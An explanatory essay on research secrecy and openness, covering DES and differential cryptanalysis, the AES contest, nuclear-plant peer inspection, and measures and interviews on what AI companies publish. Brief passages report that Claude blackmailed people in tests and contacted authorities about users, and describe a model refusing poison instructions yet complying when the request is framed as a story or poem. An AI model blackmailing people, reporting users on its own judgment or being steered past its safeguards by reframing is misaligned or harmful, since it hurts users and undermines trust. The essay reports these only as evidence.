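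The government published every step of DES but not the reasons for them. Critics were most suspicious of the S-boxes, eight tables that each replace six bits with four. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking service, had advised IBM, and many people suspected a hidden weakness. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) gave the reasons. Coppersmith, who had helped design the S-boxes, wrote that by 1974 the team knew about an attack now called differential cryptanalysis and had chosen the tables to resist it. The attack worked against many other ciphers, and after discussions with the NSA, IBM kept it secret to protect the American lead in cryptography.

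Differential cryptanalysis follows two messages that differ in a way the attacker has chosen. DES combines message bits with key bits by an operation written $\oplus$, which gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. If $a$ and $b$ are corresponding bits of the two messages and $k$ is a key bit, then

$$(a \oplus k) \oplus (b \oplus k) = a \oplus b.$$

The key cancels out, so an attacker can know how the two inputs to an S-box differ without knowing the key. Some input differences make certain output differences especially likely. The attacker can therefore guess how the difference will change over the 16 rounds of scrambling, and a pair of messages that fits the guess reveals information about the key.

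IBM's designers tried to make every such guess unlikely to come true. The best pattern that outsiders later found involves three S-boxes in every second round, and it survives two rounds with probability

$$\frac{7}{32} \times \frac{4}{32} \times \frac{5}{32} = \frac{35}{8192},$$

or about 0.4 per cent. It has to survive twelve rounds, and $(35/8192)^6$ is about one in 160 trillion. The attacker would need to have roughly 160 trillion chosen messages encrypted on the machine that holds the key, which is hopeless in practice.

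Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two Israeli cryptographers, began investigating differential cryptanalysis in 1988 and had published the attack by 1990. IBM already knew of it but had kept it secret from the public for about fifteen years. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say whether other governments also knew. According to *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, people had meanwhile designed many new ciphers on the basis of ad hoc arguments. One was FEAL, from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Researchers broke versions of it with differential methods, which its designers could have guarded against if IBM had published what it knew.

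The DES team also missed linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui of Japan developed shortly before Coppersmith's article appeared. It exploits places where the cipher behaves almost like simple addition. It needs about a tenth as much text as the differential attack, and the attacker does not have to choose the text. IBM had a rule against S-boxes in which any single output bit was close to linear, but Coppersmith did not recall a rule for combinations of output bits, which would have given more protection. More reviewers might have thought of such a rule, though nobody in the open literature did for another fifteen years.

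DES's short key, rather than either attack, made it unsafe in practice. According to an account quoted in an encyclopedia article hosted by SolarSPELL, a digital library, the NSA tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two settled on 56. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours by trying keys one after another. The critics were right to worry about the NSA's influence, but the weakness was in the published part of the design, and some of them had objected to the short key from the start.

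### An open competition

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the successor to the agency that had adopted DES, chose a replacement for DES in public. It announced the project in January 1997 and had accepted fifteen candidates by August 1998. Each team had to publish and explain its full design, and to let anyone use the cipher for free if it won.

The teams then attacked each other's ciphers, since a successful attack earned a cryptographer a reputation and removed a rival. Cryptographers broke Deutsche Telekom's entry, MAGENTA, at the first conference. In 1999 NIST reduced the field to five finalists, including IBM's entry, which Coppersmith had helped to design. In October 2000 it chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in November 2001. A decade later, the best published attack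 on the full cipher with a 128-bit key was only about four times faster than trying every key.

The attacks eliminated weaker ciphers before anyone depended on them and gave people a reason to trust Rijndael, which they left unchanged. Suppose a cipher has a flaw and each team that studies it has a 20 per cent chance of finding it. The chance that every team misses it is 64 per cent with two teams, but only 3.5 per cent with fifteen. Real teams read the same papers and overlook some of the same things, so the true gain is smaller. Publishing the design also does defenders little harm, because an enemy can take apart any of the millions of devices that contain the cipher. Its users have to rely on the secrecy of the key, which they can change quickly.

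A flaw in an AI model may be harder to fix than one in a cipher. NIST could drop a broken cipher and still have fourteen others, whereas a developer may discover that every model it knows how to train has the same weakness. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to make a poison but do so when the request is part of a story. The developer can train it to refuse that story too, but users may then put the request in a poem. Because no designer wrote the faulty rule, the developer can't correct it by replacing a table, as a cipher's designer could.

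In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested nine recent defences against images altered to fool a classifier, and defeated six completely and one partly. Publishing the attacks helped developers by showing which defences not to trust. But the AES contest had a sound design among its candidates from the start, and nobody knows whether a comparable contest between AI defences would have one.

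### Nuclear plants that inspect each other

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The instruments misled the operators, who cut back the emergency water, and about half of the reactor core melted.

Eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators also cut back the emergency water. They found the problem after about twenty minutes, and their reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, so no disaster followed. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, urged the company to warn its customers, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

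The power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December, and every company with a nuclear plant joined. The title of Joseph Rees's study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes the companies' position, because another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. In the game between Alder and Birch, this corresponds to a large $H$, the amount one company gains when another adopts a safety method. Companies also gained little by keeping a safety method secret, since most had regional monopolies and could not take each other's customers.

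About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant to watch the staff at work for roughly two weeks. The team includes employees of other power companies. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The chief executives meet in private once a year, and Rees reports that INPO's president would show them every company's results by name. This relied on embarrassment, as the Cornish engine reports had, but those reports were public. A bad rating also costs money, because the industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums.

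INPO also collects reports of faults and near misses from every plant, picks out the serious ones and tells all the other plants what to change. Its inspectors later check whether the plants have made those changes. Babcock & Wilcox's customers had needed both steps, since a warning can easily go unread.

The public sees almost none of this. In the 1980s a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, asked the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), for copies of INPO's incident reports. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could refuse, because INPO had supplied the reports voluntarily and would not normally publish them. The industry argues that people admit mistakes more readily in private. That is plausible, but the secrecy also prevents people who live near the lowest-rated plant from learning how it is rated.

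The industry's record improved greatly. In 1980 a typical American reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times per 7,000 hours of operation, roughly a year's running. By the early 1990s the figure was below two. Plants produced 56 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66 per cent in 1990 and 88 per cent in 2000. A plant that keeps breaking down cannot reach 88 per cent, although output is not itself a measure of safety. Core meltdowns are too rare to show a trend.

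INPO does not deserve all the credit. After Three Mile Island, the NRC ordered changes to equipment and control rooms, required better training and stationed more inspectors at plants. Reactors also tend to run more smoothly after their first few years, and every unplanned shutdown costs the owner a great deal in lost sales. Because every company joined INPO and the NRC regulated all of them, researchers have no comparison group.

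The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how hard it is to separate the effects of industry peer pressure and government regulation. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, criticised the plant for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and closed the plant. INPO then sent the company a severe assessment of its management, and the president and the chairman soon left. Rees concluded that INPO's peer pressure depended on having the regulator in the background. It seems likely that INPO could find problems the NRC missed, and the NRC could punish a company that ignored them.

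Both missed a dangerous fault at Davis-Besse, the plant whose warning had failed to get through in the 1970s. In 2002 workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure.

### Comparing the cases

| | Could people use the knowledge defensively? | Could others rediscover it? | Did one organisation's accident hurt all? | Was there an enforcer? |
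|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939–42 | Mainly as a warning | Yes, within weeks or months | No | None in 1939; journal editors from 1940 |
| DES and its secret attack | Yes, to design better ciphers | Yes, after about 15 years | Only partly | The government set the standard |
| AES | Yes, before adoption | Yes, with many teams looking | Only partly | NIST could reject a cipher |
| INPO | Yes, at every plant | Yes, sometimes by having the accident | Yes | The NRC, with pressure from insurers |

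The case for publishing was weakest for fission, where the findings helped attackers more than defenders. Knowing how many neutrons a nucleus releases helps someone build a bomb but does nothing to protect a city. The British government did learn of the danger from the French papers, but a private letter could have warned it too. By contrast, a cipher designer can use the details of an attack to block it, and a reactor operator who reads about a stuck valve can check their own.

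How long a secret lasts depends on how many capable people are looking for the answer and whether they know there is one. Shapin observes that the biggest secret about the atomic bomb was that it was possible, and Hiroshima revealed that to everyone. *A tale of openness and secrecy*, in Physics Today, recounts how nine scientists at the University of Pennsylvania who had played no part in the bomb project tried to work out the bomb's technical details in the autumn of 1945. An AI developer that announces a striking result but withholds the method also shows its rivals what is possible, though on a smaller scale.

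Only the nuclear power companies had a strong common interest in each other's safety. The physicists of 1939 lived in countries that were about to go to war, and Szilard would have welcomed a German failure. AI developers are somewhere in between, because a disaster at one could bring restrictions on all of them, but they compete for the same customers, which American power companies mostly did not do. INPO survived the 1990s, when several states opened their electricity markets to competition, so companies may be able to cooperate on safety even when they compete.

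Szilard's 1939 plan for secrecy had wide support but collapsed when one laboratory refused. Breit's plan worked because editors could decline to print a paper even if its author opposed secrecy. The standards body that AI developers were planning in 2026 could copy INPO's inspections and incident reports, but Philadelphia Electric had both for years and changed its practices only after the NRC closed its plant.

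## Counts of what AI companies publish and disclose

AI developers have less of a common interest in each other's safety than the nuclear power companies had, but no one can tell from their incentives alone how much they publish. Researchers have tried to measure this by counting companies' scientific papers, the papers that come with code, and the facts developers disclose about their models. Some of these counts are rising and others are falling, and few cover the methods rivals most want.

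### Start-ups with no papers

*Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups* (Loisel, Sandoval-Lentisco and Ioannidis, 2026) examines how much research is published by 317 AI companies valued at more than $1 billion. It is a preprint, a paper made public before other scientists have reviewed it. In 2016 John Ioannidis of Stanford University criticised the blood-testing company Theranos, which turned out to be a fraud, for making claims about its technology without publishing research to support them.

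Researchers looked for papers from 1998 to 2025 led by any of 317 AI unicorns, and found 1,389 reviewed papers and 688 preprints. Of the companies, 166 (52.4 per cent) had none, according to Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*. Sixteen companies produced 59.9 per cent of the papers and received 92 per cent of the citations. OpenAI had 39.4 per cent of the citations, the Chinese facial-recognition company Megvii had 26.6 per cent, and Hugging Face, which hosts other people's models and datasets, had 6.9 per cent. The other 314 companies shared the remaining 27.1 per cent.

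These results depend heavily on the counting rule, which credits a company with a paper only if one of its staff is the first or last author. In AI, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last author usually runs the research group. The rule keeps companies from getting credit for papers to which they contributed very little, but it also excludes some to which they contributed a lot. If Alder's engineers write the software for an experiment and Alder pays for the computing, the company gets no credit when the first author is a student and the last is her professor.

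The count also excludes blog posts and technical reports. Alder could explain error replay on its website in enough detail for anyone to rebuild it and still be among the companies with no papers. If one of its staff led a journal article on an unrelated subject, Alder would leave that group without revealing anything about its models. The 52.4 per cent is therefore the share of companies that have led no scientific papers, which may be quite different from the share that keep their methods secret.

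The sample includes only start-ups, so it leaves out Google, Meta and Microsoft. This is a large omission, because an earlier count, *Who is leading in AI?* (2023), found that Google and Microsoft led other companies in both publications and citations between 2010 and 2023. The sample's 317 companies also far outnumber the world's leading AI developers, so most of them must be doing something else, such as building products on top of AI. Many may have no new training method to publish.

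Citation totals also favour companies that published early, because citations accumulate over many years. Megvii had 53 papers with more than 200 citations each, against OpenAI's 30, although it is not one of the leading developers of general-purpose models. Readers cannot tell from these totals whether OpenAI publishes less now than before GPT-4.

The preprint also compares companies' valuations with their numbers of papers and finds almost no correlation (0.017). The team concluded that investors almost entirely ignore a company's scientific record. But every company in the sample was already worth more than $1 billion, and more than half had no papers. Because the comparison leaves out companies that never reached that valuation, it cannot show whether publishing helped or hurt a company's chances of reaching it.

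### Companies' share of all AI papers

Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) included companies of every size. They collected papers from the AI section of arXiv, a website where researchers post preprints, and had a language model sort them by the authors' employers.

| Authors | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Academic only | 5,241 (42%) | 18,335 (41%) |
| Industry only | 729 (6%) | 2,594 (6%) |
| Academic and industry | 2,528 (20%) | 7,441 (17%) |
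| Unknown | 4,021 (32%) | 16,462 (37%) |

The number of papers written entirely by people in industry more than tripled, but so did the total, so their share stayed at about 6 per cent. The share of joint papers seems to have fallen, but the decline may not be real, because the model left more than a third of the papers from 2025 unclassified.

Maganur and Kejriwal read 50 of the unclassified papers from each year. In the 2025 sample, 30 per cent had both academic and industry authors. If the same is true of all the unclassified papers, joint papers made up about 28 per cent of the total in 2025, against about 27 per cent in 2021. But a sample of 50 has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, which makes the 2025 estimate uncertain by about 5 points, so the share may have risen or fallen.

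They also compared the number of joint papers with what would happen if chance decided who wrote with whom. Suppose 80 per cent of authors are academics and 20 per cent work in industry. A random team of three would include both kinds with probability

$$1 - 0.8^3 - 0.2^3 = 0.48.$$

Maganur and Kejriwal's Normalized Collaboration Index is the ratio of the observed share of joint papers to the expected share. If 48 per cent of three-author papers were expected to be joint but only 24 per cent were, the index would be 0.5. They found that it was well below 1 in every major subfield. They see this as a sign of a continuing divide between universities and companies, and suggest that the cost of research on large models may partly explain it.

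The random baseline is strange, though, because people mostly write papers with colleagues at their own institution. Two universities in the same city would probably also score below 1, so a low ratio is little evidence that companies are keeping secrets.

The count gives the same weight to a bank's paper on fraud detection as to a paper on how to train a leading model. If a developer stopped describing its best models but posted twice as many minor papers, it would appear to have become more open.

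### A hundred questions for each developer

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and several other universities, measures what developers disclose rather than how much they publish. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other people can build on. The index's 100 indicators cover the data, computing power and labour used to make a model, the model itself, and what happens after its release. A developer gets a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough. For example, one indicator covers the amount of computing power used in the final training run, and another covers whether the developer has a policy on protecting whistleblowers.

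The index has appeared three times.

| Edition | Developers scored | Source of the information | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers searched public material | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | All developers sent reports | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven developers sent reports; researchers searched for the other six | 41 | 95 |

Each edition measured something slightly different, so the sharp rise and later collapse in the averages may not reflect equal changes in transparency. For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), whose stated purpose was to encourage companies to share more, the researchers gave credit for information they could find. In 2024 they asked developers for reports and published them, so a company could earn points by disclosing something for the first time. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan,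 Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators in 2024, which would account for much of the 21-point rise.

Some of the rise may also reflect which developers took part. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports that the researchers contacted 19 developers and 14 sent reports. The other five had no score, so they could not lower the average.

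The researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025. They merged the old questions about risks, limitations and trustworthiness, and added new ones, such as whether outsiders test a model for risks. Twelve indicators now cover how the developer acquired its training data, and several require a list of the five largest sources of a particular kind. A general description might previously have earned those points.

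The set of companies scored also changed. Midjourney and xAI, scored for the first time, got 14 points each. Without them, the 2025 average would have been 45.5, so including them accounts for more than a quarter of the 17-point fall.

Comparing the same companies in 2024 and 2025 removes the effect of newcomers. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Mistral and Anthropic sent reports in 2024 but not in 2025. The missing report probably lowered Mistral's score, because companies that write their own reports tend to score much higher, but Anthropic lost only 5 points without one. Meta did send a report, so its fall must have another cause. The new questions are one possible cause, but Amazon faced the same ones and its score hardly changed.

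Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023, and last and second-to-last in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, rose from 25 points to 66 over the same period, but in 2025 it no longer disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, which it had disclosed in 2024. This is better evidence of companies becoming less open than the change in the average score, because it concerns the same company and the same facts.

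Stanford's institute for human-centred AI announced the results under the heading *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The heading fits Meta and OpenAI reasonably well, Amazon poorly, and IBM not at all. IBM scored 95 points in 2025, the highest in the index's history.

A company can score high without sharing its research. The training methods category has only three indicators: the stages of training, the objective of each stage, and access to the code. Alder might gain a point or two by publishing error replay in full, but it could gain as many by disclosing its water use and an organisation chart. Releasing weights earns just one point. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta release the weights of their main models, yet averaged only 30 points.

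The index is more informative about safety than the preprint and conference counts, which do not separate safety research from other work. Making that separation would require deciding whether methods such as RLHF count as safety research. Wan and colleagues found that most companies publish evaluations of their models' risks as well as their capabilities. But the companies often give few details of their methods, and outsiders often cannot repeat the evaluations. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. Such overlap was one of the problems with SWE-bench Verified.

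Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the industry body Frontier Model Forum, finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little to gain from a very good one. If so, publishing the ranking may raise the lowest scores, much as the Cornish engine reports seem to have improved neglected engines, without giving the leading developers a reason to reveal anything valuable.

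### More code in published papers

Conference papers have become much more open over roughly the same period. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. It used a language model to check each paper for seven things that help others repeat an experiment, including code, a public dataset and a description of the hardware. Among papers that reported experiments, the share with both open code and open data rose from 11 to 64 per cent, and the share with neither fell from 29 to 4 per cent.

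Coakley and colleagues then estimated how many of the results other scientists could reproduce. They took their rates from an earlier study, in which researchers had reproduced 86 per cent of papers that shared both code and data, and 33 per cent of papers that shared only data. In 2024, 64 per cent of papers had both and 27 per cent had only open data, which gives

$$0.64 \times 0.86 + 0.27 \times 0.33 = 0.64.$$

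The same calculation gives 28 per cent for 2014. These estimates are uncertain because the 86 per cent comes from only six successes in seven attempts. The true rate for such papers could easily be anywhere from about 50 to 97 per cent, and Coakley and colleagues call the estimate highly uncertain. The rise in sharing is based on far more data, but a paper counted as having open code if it gave a link, whether or not the link worked or the code was complete. Alder could release the code for error replay without the intervals, and its paper would still count as having open code.

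Conference checklists may have contributed less to this increase than one would expect. NeurIPS, one of the five conferences, introduced a checklist in 2019 that asked authors about the details needed to reproduce their work, and others followed. Coakley and colleagues compared the trend in each of the seven items at each conference before and after the change. Only 15 of the 35 trends became steeper, which is no better than chance. The main exception was the description of hardware, especially at NeurIPS. Sharing had already been rising for years before any conference required a checklist. The checklists may still have helped, since the use of open datasets was already near its ceiling and could not keep rising at the old rate.

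### How both trends can be true

Coakley and colleagues also looked at papers with at least one industry author. These made up a smaller share of the total in 2024 than at their peak between 2018 and 2021. Before 2018, they usually gave fewer of the seven kinds of detail than academic papers did, but since then they have usually given more. The difference over the whole decade could be due to chance, but the reversal would be surprising if companies were becoming more secretive.

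A possible explanation, according to Coakley and colleagues, is that companies now hold back the work closest to their products, so most of what they still publish is ordinary academic research by people with academic habits. The code for such research gives a company little advantage over its rivals, so the company loses little by releasing it.

Suppose a company finishes ten research projects a year. In 2018 it publishes all ten and includes code with four, or 40 per cent. In 2024 it keeps the five most valuable projects secret and publishes the other five, four of them with code. The share of papers with code has doubled to 80 per cent, but outsiders get no more code than before and only half as many papers.

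This account is plausible, but the data do not establish it. The industry group includes every kind of company, and the number of industry papers can rise even as their share falls, because the total is growing so quickly. The five conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. Maganur and Kejriwal found that the number of industry papers on arXiv kept growing after 2021. Companies may therefore be publishing more papers than ever while saying less about their best models.

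The conference figures would barely change if the leading developers shared less. A student's paper with code for a small experiment counts as much as a developer's paper explaining how it trained its main model. If each of the 13 developers in the 2025 Transparency Index had 20 papers at these conferences in 2024, all with open code and data, and then stopped sharing both, the overall rate of 64 per cent would fall by only about 2 percentage points.

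### Seven hundred manuscripts from one model

On a single day in October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by a model it had not released. That is more than all the preprints Loisel and colleagues found from 317 companies over 28 years. Measuring openness by the number of documents would therefore overstate how much OpenAI changed that day.

Mathematicians can check a correct proof line by line, and use it, without knowing anything about the model that produced it. The manuscripts can therefore disclose all of the mathematics without revealing how OpenAI trained the model. Alder could likewise publish every problem its model solved and keep error replay secret.

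Releases like this also make paper counts harder to interpret. When people wrote every paper, a long publication list meant that a company had let its researchers spend a lot of time explaining their work to outsiders. A company whose model writes the papers can produce a long list with much less of its researchers' time.

All of these counts also omit the amount of research that companies finished and decided not to publish. If Alder publishes five papers, it matters a great deal whether it finished six projects that year or sixty. Only people inside the company know how many projects it finished, so the only way to find out is to ask them.

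## Interviews and surveys on why companies withhold or publish research

Journalists and researchers have asked AI company employees about papers their employers did not release. Few people have talked, and most spoke anonymously, so it matters who they were and how the interviewers found them.

### Google DeepMind's publication rules

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the AI laboratory Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Papers on generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) had to wait six months if the company considered them "strategic". Authors also had to convince several staff members before they could publish.

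The scientists said that DeepMind had become wary of papers that might help competitors, or that made Google's Gemini models look worse or less safe than rival models. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that the company held back work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A company that only wanted to look good would have published that work. DeepMind may have feared that OpenAI would respond by exposing weaknesses in DeepMind's models, but this is a guess.

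Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that DeepMind said at the time that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community. The reply did not dispute the embargo.

A fixed embargo makes more sense as a way to protect a commercial lead than as a way to prevent misuse. A paper that explains how to do something dangerous will be about as dangerous six months later, but a commercial lead may be gone by then because competitors have found the method themselves or moved on to a better one. An embargo is also milder than permanent secrecy, since Alder could keep error replay to itself through one product launch and then publish it in full.

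Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that the new rules would make it hard to imagine DeepMind releasing a project as important as AlphaFold so readily. Biologists around the world use AlphaFold to predict the structure of proteins. But the embargo covered sensitive papers on generative AI, and might not have applied to a paper on a protein model. Abildgaard's company builds AI tools for science, so she has an interest in larger companies giving their research away.

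### Unpublished safety research at OpenAI and Anthropic

The essay *On closed-door AI safety research* appeared in 2025 on LessWrong, an online forum. Its author, then on a training programme for AI safety researchers, collected public statements and questioned current and former employees. The essay draws on seven people for its account of OpenAI and Anthropic, and on the Financial Times report for DeepMind.

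Five of the seven described OpenAI. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that OpenAI publishes most of its research relevant to existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). Both may be right, because the safety work French-Owen described was mainly on practical problems such as hate speech, self-harm and biological weapons. Gao added that he might be better than the average employee at ignoring pressure.

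Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, said he had met resistance on several projects that drew attention to existential risk. A former policy researcher said getting approval to publish had come to take more work over the years, and that it was much harder to publish work that described a problem without offering a solution. A former member of the technical staff remembered more freedom on the Superalignment team, which studied how to control future AI systems, but OpenAI has since disbanded it.

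The two people at Anthropic were more positive. One said in late 2023 that the company had a policy of publishing safety research even when this hurt it commercially, although it did not publish everything. The other said more recently that researchers were "generally very free to publish things" but weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

These accounts are weak evidence that Anthropic is more open than OpenAI. Both Anthropic accounts came from current employees, while four of the five OpenAI accounts came from former employees, who can speak more freely and sometimes leave because they are unhappy. The author admits that the inquiry was neither thorough nor balanced, and thinks that ordinary causes such as lack of time probably explain most unpublished safety research.

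One truthful account is enough to establish that a company sometimes blocks papers, but testimony cannot establish how often. Suppose a company has 100 researchers, and 10 of them have had a paper blocked. If half of those 10 talk to a journalist, but only 5 per cent of the other 90 do, the journalist will hear from nine or ten people. About half of them will describe a blocked paper, although only one in ten of the company's researchers has had one.

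### Why car companies guard their crash data

Like nuclear power companies, self-driving car companies can suffer from each other's accidents. Yet they rarely share records of crashes and near-crashes beyond the legal minimum. To find out why, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed 12 people from 12 organisations in 2023, for 50 to 90 minutes each (*My Precious Crash Data*, 2025).

All 12 interviewees saw benefits in sharing data. One complained about the waste in the San Francisco Bay Area, where cars from many companies collect the same data. The interviewees didn't think privacy was a serious obstacle, since most of their companies already blurred people's faces. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that privacy may be just an excuse. Official explanations from other companies, including AI developers, may also be unreliable.

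The interviewees' main worry was that crash records reveal how a company makes its cars safe. For example, one interviewee's team used a person lying on the ground as a sign of a serious collision, because a cyclist hit by a car will probably end up there. A competitor that received the team's sorted recordings could work out this trick. It might also learn about unreleased sensors or find out where the software fails.

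Sorting the recordings is expensive too. One interviewee's company had 600 to 700 people labelling data. Interviewees saw the labelled data as a competitive asset, and one called data "the new gold" because the first company to solve a problem is the first to reach the market.

Sandhaus and colleagues found their 12 interviewees through personal contacts, which may have favoured people unusually willing to discuss company secrets. Companies in general may therefore be even more guarded than the interviewees suggested. The interviews also covered only Western attitudes, and nobody checked the answers by watching the interviewees at work.

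*On closed-door AI safety research* points out that a self-driving car company must demonstrate safety before it can deploy its product, while a language model developer does not have to. A method for avoiding cyclists therefore helps a company get its cars onto the road, so the advantage of being the only company with the method, $\Delta R$ in von Hippel's game, is large.

If governments required similar proof from AI developers, a safety method that satisfied the regulator would become more valuable to its owner. The essay lists this as a possible reason for companies to hoard safety research in expectation of stricter laws. A law that required safety but not disclosure might therefore make companies share less of what they know about safety.

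Some companies may be able to cooperate without sharing their data. One interviewee's teams were working on federated learning, in which each company improves a common model using its own recordings, then shares the improved model but not the recordings.

### Other reasons for silence

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers what companies would do with models that could greatly speed up AI research. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Eleven of the 25 worked, or had worked, at leading AI developers.

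Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, 10 expected companies to keep such models for internal use, four expected public release, and six gave a more qualified answer. Competitive advantage was the most common reason for expecting secrecy and came up in 12 interviews. Six people mentioned security or the danger of capabilities spreading.

These answers concern models, so they are only indirect evidence about papers. Ten interviewees thought that companies would keep models internal because computing power is scarce, and serving customers leaves fewer chips for research. Publishing a paper takes hardly any computing power. Ten also thought that companies would release models because they need revenue, but a paper earns nothing directly. The worry about helping competitors applies to both models and papers.

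Fear of bad publicity appears in the accounts from DeepMind and OpenAI, and Anthropic's experience suggests that the fear is reasonable. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had blackmailed people in tests and had contacted the authorities about users' wrongdoing. A reader of the LessWrong essay complained that newspapers had vilified Claude and so punished the one company that published such research. Another reader thought Anthropic had invited the criticism by presenting the behaviour as a feature, although Anthropic had called the extreme cases concerning in its report.

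If Alder is the only company to test for blackmail and publish the result, only Alder will appear in the headlines. A common test of every company's models would reduce this penalty for publishing, because readers could see whether Alder's model was worse than the others.

The interview evidence about legal risk comes from the car companies. One interviewee said that many rare events on the road involve drivers doing something illegal, so publishing the recordings would raise awkward questions about blame. An AI developer could plausibly worry that its own study of self-harm would help a bereaved family prove in court that the company had known of the danger, but none of the seven people in the LessWrong essay mentioned this.

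Keeping quiet about a known defect also carries a legal risk. General Motors knew of a faulty ignition switch that could shut off a car's engine and disable the airbags, but did not recall the cars until about ten years later. According to the essay, the company paid $625 million in compensation for 399 claims, including 124 for deaths, and forfeited another $900 million to the American government.

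The risk of misuse is the easiest reason to defend for withholding research. The essay's author supports secrecy about ways to bypass the safeguards of capable models that are already public, and had the impression that Anthropic considered the risk of misuse when it decided what to publish. But a company can also cite misuse when its real concern is competition, and an outsider who has not seen the withheld paper cannot tell which reason is the real one.

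Lack of time is probably also a major reason research goes unpublished. A good paper can take weeks that its author could spend on the next experiment. Much safety work also consists of small improvements to known methods, which researchers may not think worth writing up. The essay suggests publishing short, tentative research notes instead, which would help with these problems but not with commercial secrecy.

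Finally, developers may want to keep some material out of future models' training data. The reason is clearest for test questions, as the trouble with SWE-bench showed. The researcher Alex Turner has described a less obvious danger he calls "self-fulfilling misalignment", in which a model trained on many claims that AI systems deceive people may become more likely to deceive people.

Turner does not want pessimists about AI to keep quiet. He doubts their silence would make a difference among trillions of words of training data, and suggests that developers filter the data instead. None of the seven insiders said that a company had withheld a paper for this reason. A developer that wants to protect a test can publish the method and results and withhold only the questions.

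### What scientists will give up to publish

The best evidence that companies publish to help recruit scientists comes from biology. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 1999) examined whether scientists accept lower salaries in return for permission to publish. Simply comparing salaries would mislead, because companies that allow publication may also attract better scientists, who can command higher salaries.

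Suppose Ana is an outstanding biologist. One company offers her $80,000 without the right to publish, and another offers $60,000 with it. Ben is less sought after, and his equivalent offers are $60,000 and $45,000. For each of them, the job with the right to publish pays 25 per cent less. Ana takes the job that lets her publish and Ben takes the one that does not, so both earn $60,000. Someone who saw only the jobs they took would wrongly conclude that the right to publish costs nothing.

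Stern therefore compared different offers to the same person. In 1998 and 1999 he surveyed biologists with doctorates who were looking for permanent jobs, and found 66 who had at least two research offers, 166 offers in all. Employers that allowed publication offered about 25 per cent less pay on average. When he ignored which offers had gone to the same person, the difference disappeared.

The 25 per cent figure rests on little data. Only 123 offers had the salary data Stern needed, and more than 90 per cent of the jobs allowed publication, so the estimate depends on roughly a dozen jobs that did not. The discount was also smaller and less certain when he left out university jobs. The journal version of *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, published in 2004, still concludes that scientists pay for the right to do science.

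Even a smaller discount would matter to an employer. If salaries make up two-thirds of a company's research costs and its scientists accept 20 per cent less pay, it can employ about 15 per cent more of them on the same budget. Stern discusses a second benefit of publishing, that companies taking part in open science may hear about other people's discoveries sooner.

It is unclear whether AI researchers would make the same sacrifice. The average salary offer in Stern's survey was a little over $60,000, so the discount was worth about $15,000 a year. Leading AI developers now offer some recruits salaries that Nolan compares to those of professional athletes, along with shares that could make early employees billionaires. A researcher might refuse to give up a quarter of that, or might feel rich enough to accept the loss.

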